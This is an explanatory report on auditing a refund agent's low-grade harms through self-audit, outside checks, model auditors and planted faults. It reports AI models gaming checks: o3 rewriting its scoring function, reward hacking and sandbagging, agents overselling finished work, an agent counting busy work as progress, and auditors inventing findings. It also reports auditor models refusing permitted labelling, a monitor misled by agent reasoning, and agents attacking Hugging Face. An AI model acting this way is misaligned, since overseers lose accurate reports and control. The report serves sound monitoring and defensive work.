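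n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,820

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of reporting a change when there was none. The 0.84 gives the shop an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The second bracket measures how much the counts vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference between the rates, so small differences require far more data.

An agent that remembers 50 sessions from each period would see an average of 1.5 complaints before the change and 1 after it. It would have a 22% chance of seeing no complaints before the change and a 36% chance of seeing none after. From its log, the agent could easily conclude that a useful rule had failed or that a useless one had worked. With so few sessions, it could reliably detect only a very large change, such as a rise in the complaint rate from 3% to roughly 20%.

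Imperfect detection further increases the number of sessions needed. The classifier that Mittal and colleagues ran over Reddit posts recognized only two thirds of complaints in its test sample. If the agent does the same, it has to distinguish detected rates of 2% and about 1.3%, which takes around 5,800 sessions in each period.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", in which a model reviews past sessions for patterns such as recurring mistakes, then reorganizes the agent's memory. According to Anthropic's documentation for *Dreams*, one run can read up to 100 sessions. If a fault occurs in 3% of sessions, a random 100 will contain at least two examples about 80% of the time, which might be enough for the model to detect it. If the fault occurs in 0.5% of sessions, the chance is only about 9%. At either rate, 100 sessions are too few to show whether the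 fault has become a third less common, so a run that finds a fault may still be unable to measure its trend.

A busy shop with 1,000 conversations a day could still collect enough data in about four days for each period. A simple program could count the complaints and give the agent a total for each period, so the agent wouldn't need to remember any of the sessions. But someone would first have to decide that complaints, blocked addresses or repeated questions were worth counting.

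### Arguments about accumulating harm

Several researchers argue that AI safety work pays too little attention to harm that builds up gradually. Li and colleagues call this "trajectory neglect". They argue that a sample of acceptable answers doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. In their example, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be kind and reasonable, but if the assistant keeps confirming the same view over many sessions, the person may find it harder to consider any other.

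They also argue that accumulated harm can be more than the sum of small faults. Repetition can make a claim seem more credible, and details that a person reveals in separate tasks may become sensitive when combined. Counting incidents would miss both effects because no single session contains one.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply a similar argument to personal advice. Developers train models partly on which of two answers people prefer, which captures how an answer feels at the time but not whether the person later regrets following it. The researchers argue that a model can therefore do well in single-session tests while influencing people's beliefs and habits through many small nudges. They propose that companies offer a mode optimized and evaluated for long-term well-being, using delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals.

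Both papers argue about what to measure, but neither measures how often such harm occurs. Li and colleagues stress that their example is only an illustration and that repeated use can also help people, for instance by making them less lonely. Following individuals for months could help separate an assistant's influence from other causes, but companies would have to keep detailed personal records, and the growth of such records is one of the harms that concern Li and colleagues.

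*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports results from 847 simulated workflows, with parameters meant to represent older models such as GPT-4. The success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for those that had drifted, and drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not direct evidence of drift in real systems. Some of the results are also circular. The stability score includes how often people had to intervene, and the paper then reports more interventions in systems with low scores as a consequence of drift.

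### Errors that memory preserves

In Rath's simulation, periodically condensing an agent's history reduced drift by about half. Experiments with real models are less encouraging. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They showed the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a set of written lessons after each. After ten rounds, the model solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles when it used its lessons. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

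The solutions were all correct, so the errors must have entered as the model rewrote its lessons. The researchers identified three causes. The model grouped puzzles that only looked alike, left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, and drew overly specific lessons when it kept seeing similar puzzles. Across ten repeats of the test with 33 puzzles, the average success rate fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

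Newer models showed a milder version of the problem when they managed their own notes over 400 steps:

| Model | Without memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Every model improved before it got worse, though Claude Sonnet 5 still did better at the end than it had without notes. An operator who tests a reflective log only in its first weeks might therefore see a benefit that later disappears. But the puzzles have clear answers, and nobody has shown that lessons about what annoys customers decay at the same rate.

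Lessons about friction could also easily lose the conditions under which they apply. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that agents' written lessons often helped in similar cases but did damage in cases that only looked similar, especially when the lessons were broad. Suppose the refund agent learns to "stop asking customers for confirmation". It no longer asks about the colour of the jacket, which is an improvement, but it may also stop asking before it pays money into a new bank account.

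Deleting a bad rule may not be enough, because the error could return. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule influences what the agent does, the agent stores a record of those actions, and it later derives the same wrong rule from the record. In most of the settings they examined, rules descended from suspect rules were more often suspect themselves. This is only a correlation, and difficult tasks could have made both generations of rules look bad.

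Their evidence against keeping rules is stronger. They compared agents that stored their advice with agents that wrote fresh advice from old records for each task and then discarded it. Discarding it worked better in all four comparisons. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its advice and 26.7% when it kept it. The other three gains ranged from 3.3 to 12.3 percentage points.

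Keeping the original records also helps limit the damage from an error. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted facts in an agent's memory, and 80% of them remained at the end of the conversation. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 when another record or image still supported the right answer. If the refund agent keeps the customers' actual messages next to its lessons, it may notice if a lesson is wrong.

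Original records are only a partial solution, because they grow until the agent can't read them all. *Hippo* (2026) found that accumulating experience without consolidating it can also be worse for an agent than having no memory. The results conflict less than they seem to, since Zhang and colleagues also accept that agents will eventually have to condense their experience, but recommend doing so selectively and keeping the evidence.

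An agent's explanation of its own failure is particularly risky to store. *Honest Lying* (2026) studied agents based on Reflexion and found that they wrote false diagnoses into memory and kept acting on them despite contrary evidence. Replacing the agents' free-form explanations with facts that a program extracted from the record raised the share that mentioned the correct object from 0% to 86%. The refund agent could likewise store "payment system returned: rejected" and leave out its theory about slow banks.

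Removing a false belief can improve an agent's performance. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent that built towers in a virtual world had written in its memory file that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this belief, it built significantly taller towers. Outsiders can sometimes correct such beliefs without editing the file. In AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, other agents persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine minutes that its computer was not under attack, and Gemini's memory still contained the correction a week later. Gemini began to pursue the project's goals again but was no better at achieving them.

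### What summaries leave out

Logs also mislead by omission. When a session becomes too long for a model to process, the software usually replaces the earlier messages with a summary that the model writes. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined these summaries in a task where agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule, and after ten summaries about two were missing.

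In real coding sessions from SWE-chat, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Friction often comes from breaking this kind of instruction. If the shop tells its agent to process a refund and send the customer no more than one message, the summary is more likely to keep the refund than the limit on messages.

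Tests of task performance may not reveal the loss. For the two models that could process the longest sessions, summarizing more often made little difference to their scores, because the agents could reread their files to see what they had built. Rereading the files could not recover rules that existed only in the conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes extracting users' standing instructions and storing them separately from the summary.

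Complaints that seem resolved probably disappear in a similar way, though Salle and colleagues did not test this. An agent that summarizes its progress so that it can continue has little reason to mention a customer who accepted an apology. If it leaves out sixty such customers, a later search of the summaries will find no pattern.

### When activity counts as progress

An agent can also record that it is doing well because it is busy. In *Friction Analysis*, Bob (2026) sorts its sessions by searching its journal for words such as "no commits", "blocked" and "error", and counts any session without these words as productive. This method would also count the refund agent's conversations with false notices as productive, since the agent wrote in each of them that the refund had gone through.

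Bob reports that it had no idle sessions after adopting the rule that there is always something productive to do. When its main work is waiting for review, it turns to smaller tasks or writes a blog post. A session counts as active if it produces at least one commit. This measure doesn't show whether anyone wanted the extra work. It could also reward friction, because each extra change or comment may take time from the people whose reviews Bob is waiting for.

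The results also influence which tasks Bob chooses next. Bob describes this as correcting itself before humans notice a problem, which is possible for problems the log measures, such as repeated errors. But if the refund agent used a similar log and counted each reminder as completed work, a quiet week would lead it to send more reminders.

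## Checks outside the agent, and how to combine them with self-audit

An agent that counts its own reminders as completed work can't learn from that count that customers dislike them. The shop needs evidence that the agent didn't write, and a world-state check provides it from sources such as the payment system's records or the list of customers who have blocked the shop's address. False successes made up only 3% of failures in tau2-bench's telecoms conversations, possibly because the customer could check the phone. An experiment from July 2026 tested outside checks more directly by changing the evaluator while keeping the agent and task the same.

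### One agent and three evaluators

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave an agent the files of a small website and asked it to increase signups. The agent could change the landing page, the steps of the signup process and the marketing text. It proposed one change per cycle, and an evaluator decided whether to keep the change or undo it. There were three evaluators:

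- *Self-report* relied on the agent's own verdict. It accepted any real edit for which the agent gave a reason.
- *The strong judge* was a more capable model that read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, a comparison of the old and new versions, and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, reject by default, and beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier.
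- *The outside check* counted signups with and without the change, and accepted only changes that increased them.

The signups came from simulated users. A program measured four features of the site: whether the landing page had a clear signup button, how large the page was, how many steps signup took, and how long the text was. It combined these into a weighted sum z and gave each user a signup probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). The same simulated users returned in every cycle of a run, so chance could not make a bad change look good.

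If the agent could have edited the signup count, the count would have been another self-report instead of an outside check. Park and Choi therefore put the agent and the simulator on separate networks. Before each run, they confirmed that their controlling computer could fetch a secret string from the simulator's side and that the agent could not. The string never appeared in the agent's output or files.

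Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, or 54 cycles in total. The agent claimed in every cycle that its change would raise signups, but 56% of the changes did not. The table shows averages across each evaluator's three runs, which started from about 33 signups.

| | Self-report | Strong judge | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of six | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Share of accepted changes that brought no gain | 56% | 44% | 0% |
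| Share of real improvements accepted | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Signups at the best point | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Signups at the end | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The outside check's rule guarantees its 0%, so the judge's results are more informative. The judge was far more selective than self-report, yet four of the nine changes it accepted (44%) lowered signups. It accepted 5 of the 8 real improvements it saw and 4 of the 10 harmful changes, and with so few cases that difference could easily be due to chance.

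In one of the self-report runs, the agent recorded six improvements in a row, but a good start hid a later decline. The agent first raised signups from 33 to 104 by removing two unnecessary steps, rewriting the landing page with a clear button, and removing a verification step. It then added a line about the product's popularity, an email box and a customer's testimonial. Each addition looked like standard good practice but reduced signups, which ended at 91.

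### What the judge could not know

The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a new banner and a list of benefits because they looked clean, but signups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites because it suspected broken links, though they would have added 15 and 16 signups. The judge could work out a page's size from its files, but not how strongly users would react to that size.

Park and Choi then gave the agent a task whose success could be checked from the work alone. The site needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. On this task the same judge made no mistakes and matched the outside check. Self-report still did poorly. Half of the changes the agent accepted brought no gain, because it accepted every change without comparing the work with the list of requirements. An earlier version of the judge, which received shortened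 files, was wrong about 17% of the changes it accepted on this task. A reviewer therefore needs to see the complete work, even when the work itself shows whether the task succeeded.

Park and Choi conclude that when success shows only in the outside world, judging it requires access to outside facts, however good the judge is. This is hard to dispute in the extreme case, since no amount of intelligence can recover a fact from a transcript that doesn't contain it. It is less certain how often this matters in practice, because the experiment was a pilot with one agent, one judge and one open-ended task. Park and Choi also chose the weights that made popular additions harmful, and different weights would change the 44% figure. They defend their choice by citing research on real online experiments, where by some reports about two thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible fail to improve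 the intended measure.

Two further details affect how strong this evidence is. The original plan counted only changes with exactly zero effect as false progress, and by that definition all three evaluators would have scored 0%. Park and Choi disclose that they widened the definition to include losses, which makes sense because a loss is worse than no change. The judge's input also included its own earlier verdicts but not the signups that followed. With that data, it might have learned to give testimonials less weight, although it would then have been using outside facts too.

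The outside check helped mainly by blocking bad changes. In the main experiment, the check also gave the agent the signup figures. When the researchers withheld these and told the agent only whether the check had accepted its change, signups reached an average of 110, compared with 113 when the agent had the figures. This suggests the shop could run such a check without giving its agent the underlying data. Keeping the numbers private would also make it harder for the agent to learn how to raise the measure without helping customers.

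Real customers behave less consistently than simulated ones and take longer to react. If the shop judged each change by whether the following week was slightly better, it would keep some bad changes and drop some good ones by chance. It would need thousands of sessions to detect a small difference, as with the complaint rates in the previous section.

### When the outside measure is too narrow

An outside fact can also be a poor measure of whether a change is good. When the agent removed the step in which users verify their email addresses, signups rose, and the experiment counted this as an improvement. The judge had rejected the change because it would only increase the number of unverified accounts. The experiment counted that rejection as a mistake, though many website owners would agree with it.

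If the shop measured only how many refunds the agent completed, the agent could similarly raise that number by skipping the fraud check. A second measure, such as the number of refunds the shop later has to reverse, would reveal this. Someone at the shop also has to ask from time to time whether the measures still reflect what the shop wants, because neither the agent nor the outside check can determine that.

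### Which harms leave a fact to read

Low-grade harms differ greatly in how easy they are to check. The table applies this to the refund agent.

| Trouble | Fact to read | What the fact leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| False refund notice | Payments that actually went through | What the delay cost the customer |
| Unwanted reminders | Blocked addresses, compared with customers who got no reminder | People who delete reminders in silence |
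| Needless question | The customer's earlier answer in the transcript | Whether the customer minded |
| Five urgent messages to the warehouse | The warehouse's inbox | The clerk's lost hour |
| Condescending tone | None | Everything |
| Clerks who forget how to handle refunds | None while the agent is working | Everything |

False refund notices are the easiest to detect. A program can check every promised refund for a matching payment. It has to run late enough to catch payments that look fine when the session ends but that the system rejects overnight. It also has to read records that the agent can't edit and that come from a separate process, or the agent's mistake could also appear in the records used to check for it.

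The shop needs a comparison group to measure the effect of unwanted reminders, because customers block shops for many reasons. Suppose it picks 1,000 of its 10,000 customers at random and sends reminders only to the other 9,000. If 180 customers who get reminders (2%) and 5 who don't (0.5%) block its address, the reminders probably account for about 135 of the 180 blocks. The shop can estimate this without asking anyone whether the reminders were annoying.

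To check tone, the shop has to ask people. A short call to a small random sample of customers would be better than a survey after every exchange, which would add to the friction it was meant to measure. The shop should interpret the answers carefully, since people may rate a sycophantic agent highly even when it harms them. It should also ask people who never talk to the agent, such as the warehouse clerk.

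Lost skill is even harder to detect, because clerks may not notice it. While the agent handles every refund, the shop's records don't show whether the clerks still could. The shop could have each clerk handle a few refunds a month without the agent and compare the results with last year's. That takes time, but it is better than discovering the problem during an outage.

### How reliably models audit agents' logs

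When there is no outside fact to check the agent against, or nobody has thought to look for one, someone has to read the transcripts. Companies increasingly give this work to models because there are too many transcripts for people to read. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well models do it.

They used the MALT collection, which METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, built from 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People had reviewed 2,690 of these and labelled 1,676 as containing questionable behaviour. The two main kinds were sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately underperforms, and reward hacking, in which it cheats to get a better score. The reward hacking included 103 cases in which nobody had told the agent to cheat. For sandbagging, METR told a model to underperform, then had another model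 remove those instructions from the written reasoning.

In METR's tests, the best models had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean transcripts, they caught 80 to 90% of the transcripts that contained either behavior. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson could probably have avoided the refusals with different instructions, but they wanted to keep METR's wording.

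All the auditors caught one blatant case, in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work so that the work always passed. Some missed subtler cases, and catching more of these meant accepting more false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not when someone must catch nearly every case.

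The refund shop should expect worse results. MALT contains cheating and sabotage, which are easier to define than an annoying question, and METR warns that its instructed examples are often obvious. Bad sessions may also be rarer in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used model judges to look for agents that oversold their success, for example by declaring incomplete work finished. The judges found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 public coding sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, Zhang's organisation. If 1.8% of sessions were bad, and an auditor caught 80% of them but also flagged 5% of clean sessions, only about 23% of its flags would be right.

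A model can also accept the account of the agent it is auditing without question. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned that Sol often adopted the agent's point of view uncritically. METR (2026) estimates that the investigation used roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. Ordinary customer conversations are much shorter and would cost far less to audit.

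Hiding the agent's reasoning from the auditor sometimes helps. Klain (2026) recounts in *Confidently Incorrect* that a monitor at Anthropic flagged about 1% of an agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results. The reasoning had persuaded the monitor that the agent was in a simulation. METR found the opposite for sandbagging, where access to the reasoning was key because the behaviour often left no trace in the output. These results are consistent if reasoning helps an auditor detect a hidden intention but misleads it when the agent is sincerely mistaken. Most friction involves mistakes, so a reviewer of the refund agent should probably look at the actions before reading the reasoning.

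### Choosing which sessions to read

Auditing everything is expensive, even with a cheap auditor. Simple rules can narrow the search, and *Signals: Trajectory Sampling and Triage for Agentic Interactions* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) measured how much they help. The paper's system, developed at the cloud company DigitalOcean, looks for signs of trouble without needing a language model. These include customers who rephrase a request or ask for a human, replies that nearly repeat earlier ones, and tools that fail or run in loops. It also looks for thanks and other signs of success in the same way, since good sessions can be instructive.

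They used three methods to pick 100 recorded conversations each from tau-bench, an earlier version of the airline and shop tests that Advani analysed. Three experts then judged whether each conversation contained enough evidence to suggest an improvement to the agent, without knowing which method had picked the conversation.

| How the conversations were chosen | All | Failed tasks | Successful tasks |
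|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 76% | 41% |
| At least ten messages from the user | 74% | 84% | 50% |
| By the signals | 82% | 96% | 67% |

The last column matters most for friction because it covers conversations in which the agent did what the customer wanted. The ones experts found useful included cases of inefficient tool use and broken company rules. The signals clearly beat random selection in this column. Overall, they scored 82% against 74% for the simple length rule, but that difference could be due to chance, so a small business might reasonably start by reading its longest conversations.

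"Useful to a developer" is a looser standard than "caused harm", and the experts agreed only moderately on what met it. The users were also simulated, and real users may show annoyance differently. The method's main weakness is that it misses conversations where the agent is fluent but wrong. If a user replied "thank you!" to a false refund notice, the method would even count that as a sign of success.

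Simple rules can select transcripts for a model to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Claude reached the internet when it was supposed to have no connection. The company first used an AI-run search to select about 141,000 transcripts, but this search missed a set that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for simple signs such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. This second search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. For the refund agent, a similar sign would be the word "refunded" in a session with no successful payment call.

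Rules can also trigger help while the agent is still working. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, which watches coding agents for loops, long periods without progress, and skipped steps such as testing. A second model offers advice only when a rule detects a problem. Liu and colleagues separate detection from advice because a model that has to give advice tends to find something to correct, even in a run that is going well. DeepSeek-V3 solved 21.8% of one set of difficult tasks without help, 28.8% with advice every five steps, and 34.1% with LivePlan. The agents they tested are no longer among the strongest, and newer ones may get stuck less often.

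The shop can't estimate how common a problem is from sessions that a rule selects, because the rule picks sessions that look suspicious, so the shop also needs a random sample.

### A worked example

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 sessions in a month and 500 of them contain some low-grade harm. The agent reviews its own sessions, catching 40% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the other 9,500. The shop also tries a stricter reviewer that catches 80% of the harmful sessions but wrongly flags 10% of the others. A clerk takes five minutes to check each flag.

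| | Self-audit | Stricter reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 200 | 400 |
| False alarms | 95 | 950 |
| Precision | 68% | 30% |
| Harmful sessions missed | 300 | 100 |
| Time to check the flags | 25 hours | 112 hours |

The stricter reviewer finds 200 more harmful sessions but adds about 88 hours to the clerk's work. The extra work is probably worthwhile if each session involves a missing $40 refund, because customers get back $8,000. If the harm in each session is a needless question about a jacket, the shop would do better to fix the agent's instructions after finding the first few dozen cases.

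In practice, the shop wouldn't know that 500 sessions were harmful. It would see 295 flags from the self-audit and learn that 200 were right, which gives the precision but not the number of harmful sessions the self-audit missed. To estimate that number, the clerk can read a random sample of the 9,705 unflagged sessions. About 3.1% of them contain harm, so a sample of 300 would turn up about nine. The estimated number of misses is then 9/300 × 9,705, or about 290.

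That estimate is rough. Nine cases in 300 give a 95% range of 1.4% to 5.6% for the true share, or about 130 to 550 missed sessions, so the self-audit's recall could be as low as 27% or as high as 60%. Reading 1,200 sessions would roughly halve the width of the range. Even if the clerk found no harmful sessions among the 300, the rest could still include nearly 100.

Checking the sample takes the clerk another 25 hours, as long as checking all the self-audit's flags, but it is the only part of the arrangement that can reveal harm nobody expected. The clerk must also be able to look up payments, or they will miss every fault that doesn't appear in the transcript.

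### Why a second reviewer may add little

How much running both reviewers helps depends on whether they miss the same sessions. If their mistakes were unrelated, the stricter reviewer would catch 80% of the 300 harmful sessions that the self-audit missed, or 240. With the 200 that the self-audit caught, they would find 440 of the 500 together.

Now suppose that in 100 of the 500 sessions the payment system rejected the refund overnight, so the transcript shows no problem and neither reviewer can catch the failure. The stricter reviewer catches the other 400, including all 200 that the self-audit found. Recall is still 40% for the self-audit and 80% for the stricter reviewer, but together they find only the 400 that the stricter one finds alone, so the self-audit adds nothing but some extra false alarms.

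The overlap between the reviewers can also hide the sessions they both miss. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The shop could similarly estimate the total number of problem sessions by multiplying the numbers each reviewer found and dividing by the number both found. If their mistakes were unrelated, 160 sessions would be on both lists, and the estimate would be 200 × 400/160 = 500, which is correct. With the shared blind spot, 200 are on both lists, and the estimate is 200 × 400/200 = 400. The reviewers found 400 sessions between them, so the shop would conclude that they had found everything.

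A comparison with the payment records would help far more than another reader. If it caught 90 of the 100 overnight rejections and nothing else, its recall would be 18%, much worse than either reviewer's. But it would raise the total caught from 400 to 490, because neither reviewer can find those rejections.

Blind spots like this are likely whenever reviewers read the same text. Park and Choi's judge was a stronger model than the agent, but it applied the same standards for a good web page. Advani's five judges came from several companies, and all struggled to detect false success. Judges that review one session at a time share another blind spot. Stein, Brown and colleagues note in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that these judges miss failures visible only when several sessions are analysed together.

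When choosing a second check, the shop should therefore consider what new evidence it would add. The shop can measure this by counting the confirmed harms that only that check found.

### Dividing the work

The agent can help most by keeping a record that others can check. Each time it promises a payment, it can write down the order number, the amount and the time, so that a program can check whether the payment was made. It can also list every message it sent without a request, every question it asked, and anything it was unsure about. These entries take little effort and don't require the agent to judge itself fairly. Its own flags are worth following up, since most were right in the example, but a missing flag is very weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

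A model in a fresh context can then read the sessions that the agent or the simple rules have flagged, plus some random ones. It needs the complete transcripts, including tool results, and it should quote the passage that supports each finding, since Tang and colleagues had to discard nearly half of their first-pass findings. Zhang's instructions for judges are a useful template. They define the behaviour, explain how to decide, give worked examples, and let the judge mark a case as a "tough call". The shop should ask for suggested improvements in a separate step, because asking for them during the review could lead the reviewer to invent problems.

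A program should check anything that can be verified against facts outside the agent. It can compare promised refunds with completed ones every night, count blocked addresses in the groups with and without reminders, and track how many messages the agent sends to the warehouse. The program should also compute totals across sessions. It should cover every session, because it costs almost nothing to run and its mistakes have different causes from a reader's. The agent should not be able to change the records or the program.

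People do the work that neither models nor records can do. They check the flags that could lead to a change, read the random sample, and talk to a few customers and clerks. They also decide what counts as friction. If customers like being asked about the colour of the jacket, the shop should change the reviewer's instructions rather than the agent.

The shop can adjust this plan to how serious the harm is. False refund notices justify checking every session, while a slightly stiff tone may justify only ten phone calls a month.

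### Testing the arrangement with planted faults

The shop can find out whether all this works by planting mild faults and seeing which ones the checks catch. It should do so in a copy of its systems with simulated customers, so that nobody loses money. Because of self-attribution bias, the faults have to appear in the agent's own work. The shop therefore has to arrange for the agent to make the mistakes itself, as Khullar and colleagues did with unsafe code. For example, it could:

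- have the test payment system accept a refund and reject it after the session, so that the agent writes a false notice in good faith
- hide the customer's earlier answer while the agent works, so that it asks again, and restore the answer before the review
- add a line about encouraging feedback to the agent's instructions in some sessions, so that it sends extra reminders

The more faults the shop plants, the more precisely it can estimate the self-audit's recall. If the self-audit catches 20 of 50, its true recall could be from about 26% to 55%. If it catches 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. The shop should count each type of fault separately, because the self-audit could have a good average and still miss every fault involving reminders.

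Sessions without a planted fault matter just as much. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a test on 100 clean sessions would produce about one false alarm, too few to distinguish 1% from 3%. A thousand sessions would give a usable estimate. Clean sessions also stop a reviewer from scoring well by flagging everything. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem when they trained models to investigate other models with planted behaviours. Under two of their reward schemes, the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Basing the reward on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same target worked better, but the researchers still needed targets with nothing wrong to keep false alarms low.

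The shop should run the test with all the checks on, then look at what each one caught alone. The overnight rejections are a good test of the arrangement because only the payment check should catch them. A reviewer that flags them from the transcript alone is probably flagging refunds in general. If every check misses a fault, that suggests a shared blind spot, and the shop needs new evidence rather than another reader.

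Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the shop should compare the test result with its monthly sample. Suppose the self-audit catches 85% of the planted faults, but the clerk's reading of random sessions indicates that it catches between 27% and 60% of real harm. The planted faults are then too obvious, and the shop can build the next set from cases that the clerk found and the self-audit missed.
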